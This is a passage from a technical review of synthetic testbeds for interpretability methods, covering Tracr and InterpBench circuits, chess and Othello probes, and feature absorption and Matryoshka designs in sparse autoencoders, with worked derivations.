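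The task also doesn't determine which mechanism a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that one-layer transformers use a few frequencies for addition while simple MLP networks use all of them, and that different training settings produce different circuits. A researcher using such a network as a testbed therefore has to analyse that particular network. Still, the periodic solution appears in quite different architectures. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that performs modular addition on images.

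### Tracr: programs compiled into weights

Researchers can avoid analyzing a network by hand if they write its mechanism first. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Operations on each position separately become MLPs, and operations that combine positions become attention heads.

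One example program computes, at each position, what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". An MLP marks each "x" with 1 and everything else with 0. An attention head then averages the marks up to the current position, so the input "xacx" gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network has 14 dimensions, 12 for the inputs and two for the program's variables. Each variable has its own dimensions, perpendicular to all others, so the researcher knows the latent variables, their directions and the mechanism.

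Trained networks are less tidy than compiled ones, so to make the compiled networks more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a single matrix to compress the activations into fewer dimensions, leaving all other weights fixed. The example program needed only six dimensions. With eight, the compressed network mostly kept the needed variables in separate dimensions and dropped the symbols "a", "b" and "c", which the program never uses. The input "x" and the mark for "x" carry nearly the same information, and their directions partly overlapped. Elhage and colleagues had seen a similar overlap between correlated features when dimensions were scarce.

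But compression can make the known answer inaccurate. A compressed version of a network compiled from a sorting program was almost perfectly accurate, but its activations had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The original network stored each item's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, whereas the compressed network apparently stored it as a number along one dimension. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly, even though only one matrix had changed.

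### InterpBench: training a network to follow a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) objected that most weights in a Tracr network are zero and none of its features are in superposition, so a method tuned on such networks may not work well on trained ones. They trained new networks by gradient descent to implement the same circuits.

Their training relies on swapping activations. Take two inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$. Run the network on $b$, but give one component the activation it would have had on $s$. Do the same to the matching variable $V$ in the program, and penalise the network if the two outputs differ. With $H_V(b,s)$ for the program's output after the swap and $N_V(b,s)$ for the network's, the penalty is

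$$\ell\bigl(H_V(b,s),\; N_V(b,s)\bigr).$$

This method, interchange intervention training, already existed, but it leaves a loophole. Suppose the program has one variable, equal to $3x+2$, and the designer assigns it to component A. An unassigned component B could compute $3x$ and pass it to A, which would merely add 2. Every swap at A would give the correct output, although B did most of the work. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the activations of each unassigned component $U$ and penalise any departure from the correct answer $y_b$ for the base input:

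$$\ell\bigl(y_b,\; N_U(b,s)\bigr).$$

A third term rewards correct answers when nothing has been swapped.

Of the benchmark's 86 networks, 85 implement compiled programs. Fifty-nine of those programs come from *TracrBench* (2024), a collection of RASP programs written by language models. The remaining network implements a simplified circuit for a language task, in which the model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers had already identified a circuit for this task in GPT-2, and many evaluations treat that circuit as the correct answer. Gupta and colleagues found that some components of GPT-2 outside the circuit affect the output more than some inside it.

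On the 16 main networks and the language-task network, swapping a component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs, and usually none. Replacing its activations with their average gave the same result. But the known circuits did not always hold when activations were set to zero. In one network, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of outputs. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may not be entirely true, but point out that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it can push a network into states that it never enters on real inputs.

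The group compared methods by how well they ranked a network's true connections above its false ones. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which works backwards through the network and tests each connection by intervention, did best or tied for best. It beat Subnetwork Probing, which learns by gradient descent which components to keep, with a p-value of about 0.0004. The effect size was 0.74, so a randomly chosen ACDC score had roughly a 74% chance of exceeding a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing score. An earlier comparison on a few circuits, most of them found by hand, had not shown which of the two was better. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, did poorly, but a variant that smooths the gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

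The training procedure may have influenced this ranking. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, perhaps because they had trained the networks until they passed every swap test. They suggested that the small gradients hurt the methods that rely on gradients, so those methods could do better on ordinary networks. Researchers still use both kinds of network. For example, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses Tracr's compiled transformers and more realistic versions retrained from them.

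### Chess and Othello

A board game supplies many more concepts than an arithmetic task, and the network can train normally. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used Othello-GPT and a chess network of the same design. The chess network was trained on the move lists of 16 million human games and chose a legal move 99.8% of the time. For each game, they trained over 500 SAEs on activations from the sixth of the network's eight layers.

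The known answers are properties of the board, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece) and Othello has 128. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg had found that the Othello network represents pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of by colour. To avoid this complication, the group used only activations from just before White's move.

They scored the SAEs in two ways. For coverage, they took the highest F1 that any single SAE latent achieved in detecting each property, and averaged these scores over all properties. Board reconstruction can use several latents to detect the same property. They used 1,000 games to find the latents that are at least 95% precise for some property. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property was present whenever one of its precise latents fired, and computed the F1 of the predicted board. A latent that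 fires only when there is a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4 helps to reconstruct the board, but has a low F1 for either property because it misses most cases.

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

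The untrained network is a necessary comparison because a latent that fired on every position would still get an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$ for a property present in a share $p$ of positions. On the trained networks, the gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that the SAEs captured most of the board, but largely through latents for situations narrower than "this piece on this square". The probes show that the information was available in linear form.

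SAEs with 8,192 latents and SAEs with 4,096 scored equally well on the usual measures, which are sparsity and the game network's performance on reconstructed activations, but the larger SAEs had better coverage and reconstruction scores.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the properties. A latent would receive no credit for representing a pattern that the network uses but they didn't list, and a listed property might be readable from the activations even if the network doesn't use it. They added a second list of strategic properties for chess, such as whether a piece is pinned, but this also came from human knowledge of the game.

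The features of a board game may also be denser than those of a language model. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that in the late MLP layers of an Othello network 128 dimensions wide, an average of nearly 128 SAE latents fired at once. It describes Othello as a reasonable simple stand-in for language models, but names this density as a key difference. Othello is still used as a testbed, for instance in *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which is about detecting rule violations in Othello-GPT.

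### The toy model of circuit superposition

The original toy model is too easy a test for methods that decompose a network's weights, such as stochastic parameter decomposition. Each of its weights serves a single feature, so the features' mechanisms share no weights, even when the features overlap in the activations. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) considered it very unlikely that real networks separate their circuits this way, since it would limit how many circuits fit into a given set of weights.

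This network has the same architecture and sparse inputs, but is trained to output $Ax$ instead of $x$, where $A$ is a matrix of random numbers between 0 and 3. It has ten inputs, five hidden units and ten outputs. Every output now depends on every input, so the weights from the hidden units to each output must serve all ten inputs at once.

Their method, L3D, takes pairs of inputs and computes gradients that measure how small changes to each weight would alter the difference between the two outputs. It then looks for a set of directions in weight space, called subnetworks, such that only a few are needed to reconstruct the gradients for any pair. An SAE does something similar with activations. On the new model, L3D found ten subnetworks, one for each input. The entries of $A$ estimated from them closely matched the true ones, up to scale ($r^2 = 0.92$).

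The reconstruction error was 6.4%, lower than the 19% on the original toy model with five features in two dimensions. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the 19% to interference in so small a space. The error therefore does not reliably indicate how hard a testbed is or whether the decomposition is right. When a deeper network learned to square each of five inputs, L3D again found one subnetwork per input, but with an error of 32%, probably in large part because its settings allowed fewer than one subnetwork per sample on average. On one block of a small language model, the error was 40%. Many of the subnetworks seemed interpretable, but the group could not tell whether they were the right ones without a known answer.

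### One task at a time

Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case analysis, which serves the same purpose as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's lower-bound test. Lindner and colleagues also regard tests on compiled networks as a minimum bar, but they add that a method might rely on properties that real networks have and compiled ones lack. Such a method could fail the test and still work in practice. The small gradients in InterpBench make this a real possibility, so researchers should find out why a method failed there before discarding it.

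These tests also cover only a small part of what a method must do on a language model. Each InterpBench network performs one task, and Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs on these networks because the networks have too few features. A language model has many skills, most of which are not needed for any given text, and a method has to separate them as well as explain each one. In modular addition, all numbers are equally common, so there is no long tail of rare ones. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested recovered frequent features and missed rare ones, a failure that could not show up on such data.

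The chess and Othello properties are more numerous, but they too lack a taxonomic hierarchy. Many are mutually exclusive because two pieces cannot occupy the same square. The list includes "white knight on f3" and "white bishop on f3" but not their parent, "white piece on f3". An SAE latent for that broader property would therefore score low, and the scores cannot be used to tell whether a narrower latent has absorbed part of it. Formal grammars build a hierarchy into an exactly specified task, but it is usually a hierarchy of parts and wholes.

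## Small datasets with parent and child features

A taxonomic hierarchy needs only two features, a parent and a child that occurs only when the parent does. SAE researchers have studied such pairs in datasets with as few as four features, which have helped explain errors that SAEs make on language models. Disentanglement researchers, who work with other kinds of autoencoder, had already encountered a similar problem.

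### Hierarchical factors in disentanglement research

Disentanglement methods train a network to compress data, usually images, into a short list of numbers called a code. Each number is meant to track one of the factors that generated the data, such as an object's size or colour. Most build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), which limits how much information the code can carry. Several also penalise statistical dependence between the numbers, because their designers assume the true factors are independent. The usual test images satisfied this assumption. Livezey, Hwang and Bouchard (2019) argued in *Hangul Fonts Dataset* that research datasets had either very little hierarchical structure or too much complexity to analyse, and offered images of Korean characters as a middle ground.

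*Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2021) introduces datasets in which some factors exist only for some samples. Each image in the Spaceshapes dataset shows a moon, a star or a ship at some position. A moon also has a phase, a star has a sharpness and a ship has an angle. Some ships have a jet, and only those have a jet length. The other datasets, Chopsticks, contain line segments that vary in slope, height or both. A coin flip determines whether to cut the segment and shift its right half. Each cut adds factors, and the procedure repeats up to a fixed depth.

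Ross and Doshi-Velez compared six existing methods with their own, which first infers the hierarchy from the data and then trains an autoencoder to follow it. Their method scored highest on all nine datasets and almost perfectly on six. It recovered the exact hierarchy on eight, and on the ninth it generally found 12 of the 14 nodes. The existing methods usually mixed several factors together, and many did worse as the penalty on dependence grew stronger. A jet length can exist only if there is a ship, so making all parts of the code independent would misrepresent the data. They penalised dependence only across samples in which a factor exists. On the Chopsticks dataset where they tested this choice, the ordinary penalty did not help even when they supplied the true hierarchy.

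The usual scores had a similar flaw. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained one model with labels to reproduce the true factors, so a good score should have rated it as nearly perfect. Only the two scores they designed did so consistently. They also noticed that the true factors of a hierarchical dataset are partly a choice. One could merge phase, sharpness and angle into a single factor whose effect depends on the shape, or give each shape its own pair of position factors, without changing the images. They designed their main score to give the same result in each case.

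*Boxhead* (Chen, Dittadi and colleagues, 2021) uses a different kind of hierarchy. Each image shows a cube in a simple room, and the cube has a large coloured square on it made of four smaller squares. The generating program picks an overall hue for the large square, then draws each small square's hue from a distribution centred on that hue. In the variant with the strongest dependence, the overall hue also depends on the cube's hue, and the small squares stay within 0.1 of the overall hue on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two variants draw the overall hue at random and let the small squares vary more freely around it.

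The group trained 480 models, half with a single-layer code and half with a multi-layer code. The multi-layer models did better on both the coarse factors and the fine ones (the small squares' hues). Even small multi-layer models separated the fine factors better than large single-layer models did. The small squares affect few pixels, so a single-layer code with little capacity tends to leave them out and encode coarse factors instead. All models separated the fine factors better in the variants with weaker dependence.

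Boxhead's hierarchy is closer to a compositional one, because the small squares make up the large square and every factor is present in every image. Spaceshapes is closer to the taxonomic hierarchies that SAE researchers study.

### Why the sparsity penalty favours absorption

A standard SAE does not penalise dependence, but its sparsity penalty causes a different problem, the feature absorption seen earlier with animals, dogs and birds. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named the problem and proved that the sparsity penalty favours it, and an example with two features is enough to show why.

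Suppose the parent's direction $f_1$ and the child's direction $f_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and both features have strength 1 when active. The parent is active in 25% of samples and the child in 5%, always together with the parent. The activations are therefore $f_1$ in 20% of samples, $f_1 + f_2$ in 5%, and zero in the remaining 75%. An SAE with two latents can reconstruct these samples perfectly in at least two ways.

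| | Separate SAE latents | Absorbing SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent 1 | $f_1$ | $f_1$ |
| Direction of latent 2 | $f_2$ | $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Parent alone (20%) | latent 1 fires at 1 | latent 1 fires at 1 |
| Parent and child (5%) | both fire at 1 | only latent 2 fires, at $\sqrt{2}$ |
| Expected L0 | 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Expected L1 penalty | 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05$\sqrt{2}$ ≈ 0.27 |

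The absorbing solution is sparser by both measures and reconstructs the data equally well, so it has a lower loss than the correct solution. Its penalty is 0.27 if every latent's direction has length 1. SAE researchers often require this because an SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by using longer directions and smaller activations. Chanin and colleagues' proof doesn't rescale the second direction, $f_1 + f_2$, to length 1, so the penalty in their version is 0.25.

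Their proof also shows that the SAE can reach absorption gradually. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, let latent 1 respond to $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and latent 2 have the direction $f_2 + \delta f_1$. When both features are active, latent 1 fires at $1-\delta$ and latent 2 fires at 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2 .$$

This is exact for every $\delta$. If $p_{10}$ is the probability of the parent alone and $p_{11}$ the probability of both, the expected L1 penalty is

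$$p_{10} + (2-\delta)\,p_{11},$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. Gradient descent can therefore move from the separate solution to full absorption without ever increasing the loss. This holds for any positive weight on the penalty, so a weaker penalty does not remove the incentive. The proof compares only solutions of this form and leaves open whether some other arrangement would have a lower loss still.

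Absorption is advantageous because the child never appears without the parent. If the two features were independent with the same frequencies, the child would appear without the parent in 3.75% of samples and with it in 1.25%, so an absorbing latent would wrongly add the parent in three quarters of the child's appearances.

The absorbing solution is arguably not wrong, because the same samples could come from two mutually exclusive features, "parent without child" in 20% of samples and "parent with child" in 5%. A researcher cannot rule this out from the activations alone without a further assumption, such as that feature directions are perpendicular. The designer of a synthetic dataset knows which features generated the samples, but a researcher studying a language model needs evidence that the model itself uses the parent's direction even when the child is present.

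### Absorption with four features

Chanin and colleagues tested the argument with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was active in 25% of samples and the other three in 5% each, and the SAE had four latents. When all the features were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When feature 1 (the child) could occur only with feature 0 (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was active, and the child's latent pointed along a mixture of the parent and child directions. The SAE still recovered the other two features perfectly.

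They then let the parent's strength vary. The absorption was only partial, because a single latent fixes the ratio between the two features and cannot reproduce every combination. The parent's latent made up the difference. It fired at 1.00 when the parent was active alone at strength 1, but only at 0.22 when the child was also present. When the child was present and the parent's strength fell to 0.75, the parent's latent stopped firing.

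In another version, the child appeared with the parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. The parent's latent fired at 0.67 when the child was present and at 1.00 when it was absent. Partial absorption therefore doesn't require a strict hierarchy.

The group also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty and instead keeps the largest activations across a batch of samples, so that an average of $k$ latents are active per sample. This test used 12 features. The parent was active in 40% of samples, the child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten in 15%. This gives an average of 2.14 active features per sample, and the group set $k$ to 2. Absorption would lower the average number of latents needed per sample to 1.90, so the SAE could stay within its limit by absorbing the parent but not by representing every feature separately. With $k$ above 2.14, both solutions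 would reconstruct the data perfectly, and the experiment does not show which one the SAE would learn.

### First letters in language models

For their test on language models, Chanin and colleagues chose spelling because it provides an indisputable hierarchy. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The token "short" always starts with S, so "short" is a child of "starts with S". The researchers gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples of words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. They compared linear probes for the 26 letters with the latents of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained by Google DeepMind on this model. No SAE identified first letters as well as the probes did.

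One SAE had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S and reached an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent that responds to variants of "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as the first latent did on other words, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

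Two interventions showed that this contribution affected the model's output. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. When the group first removed the probe's direction from it, zeroing the latent had no significant effect. The model evidently used the "starts with S" direction on "short" as well. This answers the objection that "short" might be a separate feature, at least for this word and this SAE.

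To measure how often this happens, the group looked for words on which the probe was right but all the latents for the letter were inactive. They counted a case as absorption if removing one latent had a clearly larger effect than removing any other and that latent's direction partly matched the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. The rate was higher in larger and sparser SAEs. They also found absorption in their own SAEs for two other small language models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

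The measure probably underestimates absorption, as Chanin and colleagues acknowledge. It misses partial absorption and cases in which several latents share the parent's content. They also could not apply it after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to the position where it outputs its answer.

### Feature splitting

A larger SAE often replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones, a change called feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". They detected such cases with probes that could use only a few SAE latents. Going from one latent to two raised the probe's F1 for the letter L by about 0.08, while each further latent added less than 0.01. They did not consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because a researcher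 can easily find both latents and combine them.

The incentive behind absorption can also remove a parent's latent altogether. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of punctuation. Every punctuation mark is some specific mark, such as a comma or a full stop. If the SAE has a latent for each mark and each one includes the "punctuation" direction, a separate punctuation latent is redundant, and without it only one latent fires per mark instead of two. If the SAE has latents for only some of the marks, the punctuation latent remains but doesn't fire on the marks that have their own, which is absorption. The size of the SAE therefore affects which outcome a researcher sees.

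Bussmann and colleagues traced this change in a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", each of which had its own latent.

Purely sparse data, in which all features are independent, should not produce splitting. If the SAE has fewer latents than there are features, extra latents can represent the missing features, which are unrelated to those already represented. Once every feature has a latent, further latents could only represent combinations of features. But in Korznikov and colleagues' test, where each independent feature was active in 0.625% of samples, any given pair appears together in only about one sample in 25,600, and each feature occurs without the other in over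 99% of its appearances. The SAE would still need the original latents, so no broad latent would break up into narrower ones.

SAEs for language models behave differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Bussmann and colleagues report that when the SAE doubled in size, only a third of the larger SAE's latents represented new concepts. If the smaller SAE had 3,000 latents, 4,000 of the larger one's 6,000 would cover concepts that the smaller one covered with 3,000. This is evidence that the model's features are not simply sparse and independent. It is weaker evidence for a taxonomic hierarchy, because a feature that varies continuously along a curved surface, or manifold, could also be split among more latents as the SAE grows.

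### Composed features

SAEs may also merge features that have no parent or child. Suppose every object has one of three colours and one of three shapes. An SAE could represent these with six latents, two of which fire for each object. If it instead used nine latents, one for each combination such as "red triangle", only one would fire for each object. The sparsity penalty therefore favours composed features when the SAE has enough latents, even if colour and shape are independent.

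In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested this with two features of one kind, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two of another, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Every sample contained exactly one feature of each kind, and all four combinations were equally common. They trained a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy network with two hidden dimensions on these samples, then trained SAEs on its hidden activations. The network placed $x_1$ and $x_2$ in opposite directions on one axis and $y_1$ and $y_2$ in opposite directions on the other. The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals between the axes, which represent combinations such as $x_2$ with $y_1$.

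In the first dataset, the two active features always had equal strength. Only one of the five SAEs the group examined closely found any of the intended features. In the second, the strengths were independent, which the group expected to make the original features easier to find. Instead, the SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly.

A reader commented that the first dataset did not contain the features the group had in mind. If the two strengths are always equal, every sample lies on a diagonal, so four exclusive features, each active in a quarter of the samples, would produce the same data. Anders agreed that the "true" features in the data were not the ones he had claimed, so the SAEs had not really composed anything.

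The result for the second dataset follows from the L1 penalty. Call the two strengths $a$ and $b$, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Latents along the axes would fire at $a$ and $b$, a total of $a+b$, which averages 1. Latents along the diagonals would fire at $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $|a-b|/\sqrt{2}$. These add up to

$$\sqrt{2}\,\max(a,b),$$

which averages 0.94. The diagonals give a slightly lower penalty even though two latents still fire on almost every sample. L0 does not improve, so this is a peculiarity of the L1 penalty. The argument that one "red triangle" latent can replace two others does not apply here.

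Leask and colleagues looked for composed features in language-model SAEs by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first SAE's latents. If a latent's direction is a sum of more basic ones, the meta-SAE may be able to decompose it. Chanin and colleagues cite an earlier example in which a latent for "Einstein" decomposed into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Leask and colleagues found that latents in a larger SAE often decomposed into combinations of latents from a smaller one.

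They conclude that SAEs do not find a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. They recommend looking for other methods or choosing an SAE size that suits the task. Absorption would produce the same pattern, because an absorbing latent's direction is the child's direction plus the parent's. But a meta-SAE, like the SAE it examines, can return a sparse decomposition without showing that the parts are features the model uses.

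### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE to keep broad and narrow latents side by side. The name refers to nested Russian dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and training requires the first few to reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full set. With $\mathcal{M}$ for the list of group sizes and $\hat{x}^{(m)}$ for the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the reconstruction loss is

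$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}^{(m)}\|^2 .$$

The parent and child example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose there are two latents and the group sizes are 1 and 2. If latent 1 fires whenever the parent is active, the first group fails to reconstruct only the child's direction in the 5% of samples where the child is present, for an expected error of 0.05. If latent 1 is silent in those samples, the first group fails to reconstruct both directions, and the error is 0.10. This gap in latent 1's firing adds 0.05 to the loss but reduces the L1 penalty by about 0.03 times the penalty's weight. If the loss includes the penalty only once, for the full set of latents, the gap lowers the total only when the weight exceeds about 1.7.

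The nested loss creates a smaller distortion of its own. A single latent can reduce the first group's error from 0.05 to 0.038 by tilting about 13 degrees from the parent towards the child. This is an example of feature hedging, in which an SAE latent mixes correlated features because the SAE has too few latents to represent each feature separately.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on a synthetic tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions. Each feature can occur only if its parent does, with a set probability for each branch, and some siblings never occur together. On average, 1.23 features are active per sample. They trained a standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with 20 latents each. The standard SAE's latents for parent features were inactive when the child features were active, while the Matryoshka SAE's stayed active. The Matryoshka SAE's learned directions also matched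 the true ones with only small overlaps.

The comparison favoured the Matryoshka SAE because its sparsity penalty adjusted automatically during training to reach the true average of 1.23 active features. The paper's appendix lists this adjustment only for the Matryoshka SAE. An SAE that absorbs parent features would fall below that average, so the target may have discouraged absorption. The paper presents the toy result in plots of directions and activations, without testing each component separately.

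The evidence from Gemma-2-2B does not depend on a known sparsity. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents, in five nested groups of which the smallest had 2,048. They compared them with BatchTopK SAEs at an average of 40 active latents per token:

| | Matryoshka SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
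| Explained variance | 70% | 72% |

The Matryoshka SAEs were also better at isolating single concepts, such as gender in a dataset where it was linked to profession. For the largest SAEs in a separate comparison, meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance in the directions of the Matryoshka latents and 55% for the BatchTopK latents, so the Matryoshka latents seem to share somewhat less content with one another.

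The slightly worse reconstruction is expected, since absorption is one way a standard SAE reconstructs more with fewer latents. Training also took about 50% longer. With three groups instead of five, the SAE disturbed the language model's predictions less but absorbed more. With ten groups, it absorbed slightly less but disturbed the predictions more, and its latents were harder to interpret.

On Karvonen and colleagues' chess and Othello models, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs, and somewhat worse when many latents were active. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that 150 or more active latents are too many for the chess network's 512 dimensions. Any benefit may also not have shown up in the scores, because the list of board properties contains no parent features, so an SAE would not score higher for keeping its general latents intact.

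*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training does not guarantee that the same useful latents will appear in every training run or at every level of sparsity.

### A different toy in every paper

These synthetic datasets are small enough for a researcher to inspect every latent, and each has its own design:

| Dataset | True features | Dimensions | How the features depend on each other |
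|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues, main test | 4 | 50 | one child under one parent |
| Chanin and colleagues, BatchTopK test | 12 | 50 | one child under one parent |
| Anders and colleagues | 4 | 2 | one feature from each of two exclusive pairs |
| Bussmann and colleagues | 20 | 20 | a tree, with some exclusive siblings |

Only Anders and colleagues use more features than dimensions, and their data contain no parent and child features. So none of these tests combines a taxonomic hierarchy with superposition, although researchers suspect that language models contain both. Leaving out superposition made it possible to attribute the errors to the hierarchy. But an SAE that separates 20 features when there are enough dimensions for each to have its own might still fail if the features' directions overlap.

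The researchers also chose the frequencies by hand, and the strength of the incentive depends on them. In the two-feature derivation, absorbing a child that is active in 5% of samples reduces the L1 penalty by about 10%. If the child were active in 0.01% of samples, the reduction would be about 0.02%, so a single rare child adds very little incentive. But a first-letter feature has many words as children, and the total incentive depends on how common those words are and how many have their own latents. Researchers cannot predict that total from a toy model with one child, so they have to measure absorption rates in language-model SAEs.

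The differences in design also make results hard to compare. Chanin and colleagues used an L1 penalty in one test and a fixed average number of active latents in another, while Bussmann and colleagues adjusted the penalty to match the true sparsity. Some studies have shared code. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) extended Bussmann and colleagues' synthetic tests to an SAE that selects its latents one after another, and SynthSAEBench has since scored Matryoshka SAEs on a much larger common dataset.

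In most of these toy datasets, a child feature also either requires its parent or is unrelated to it. In ordinary text, many related words and ideas, such as "doctor" and "hospital", are only more likely to occur together. Chanin and colleagues moved slightly closer to such data by testing a child that appeared without its parent 5% of the time.

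## Correlated features and datasets built from word counts

Words such as "doctor" and "hospital" are correlated, although neither implies the other. Suppose two features are each active in 40% of samples. If they are independent, both are active in 16%. A correlation of +0.4 raises this to about 26%, and a correlation of −0.4 lowers it to about 6%. In a taxonomic hierarchy each feature has only a few parents and children, but it can be at least mildly correlated with thousands of others. Researchers have studied such correlations by taking them from real text and by setting them by hand.

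### Bag-of-Words Superposition

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues kept Elhage and colleagues' toy network but replaced its independent features with words from real text. They call this setting Bag-of-Words Superposition. They discarded prepositions and other very common words from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words that remained. Each sample is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that records which of these words appear anywhere in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The training set has about 1.6 million samples.

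With $m$ hidden dimensions and an input list $x$, the network's output for word $i$ is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\,x_j + b_i\Bigr),$$

where column $W_i$ is the word's direction. The sum is the interference from the other words in the sample, which in the independent-feature model is only noise for the ReLU to remove.

### Constructive interference

Interference can improve reconstruction when words are correlated. Suppose a network with one dimension and no biases has to reconstruct two words, such as "December" and "Christmas". Each word appears in a share $p$ of samples, and a share $s$ of the samples containing either word also contain the other.

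If the words point in opposite directions, $W = (1, -1)$, the network is exactly right when one word is present. When both are present they cancel, both outputs are zero, and the squared error is 2. If the words share a direction, $W = (1/\sqrt2,\, 1/\sqrt2)$, both outputs equal $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. When both words are present, each supplies half of its own output and half of the other's, so the reconstruction is exact. When only one is present, both outputs are 1/2 and the squared error is 1/2. The expected losses are

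$$\text{opposite: } 2ps, \qquad \text{shared: } p(1-s).$$

The shared direction has the lower loss when $s$ is above one third, however rare the words are. For independent words, $s$ equals $p$, so if each appears in 10% of samples, the loss is 0.02 for opposite directions and 0.09 for a shared one. If the words are just as frequent but 60% of their appearances coincide, the loss is 0.12 for opposite directions and 0.04 for a shared one.

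As a result, a network with one dimension loses the difference between the two words. With hundreds of dimensions, the representations of related words can overlap without being identical, and many other words can reinforce each one.

Weight decay also favours the shared arrangement. In the example, the squared lengths of the columns add up to 2 for opposite directions and 1 for a shared one. In larger networks that filter out interference, this total is roughly the number of represented words. In a network that projects the data onto its $m$ main directions of variation, it is exactly $m$. With 10,000 represented words and 1,000 dimensions, the projection's total is about a tenth as large. The projection reconstructs the data well only if most of their variance lies in those $m$ directions, which requires strong correlations.

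### Circles and clusters

Prieto and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 12 features arranged like the months of the year, so that neighbours tend to be active together. With fewer than six dimensions, the network placed the features in a circle, as PCA would. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, as also happens with independent features. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension.

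In WikiText, "January" appears more often with "February" and "December" than with "August", and PCA applied to the data alone arranges the twelve months in a circle. The columns that a network with 1,000 dimensions learned for these words also form a circle. The columns for "Christmas" and "summer" point towards those of the months in which they fall, so "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". If a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel.

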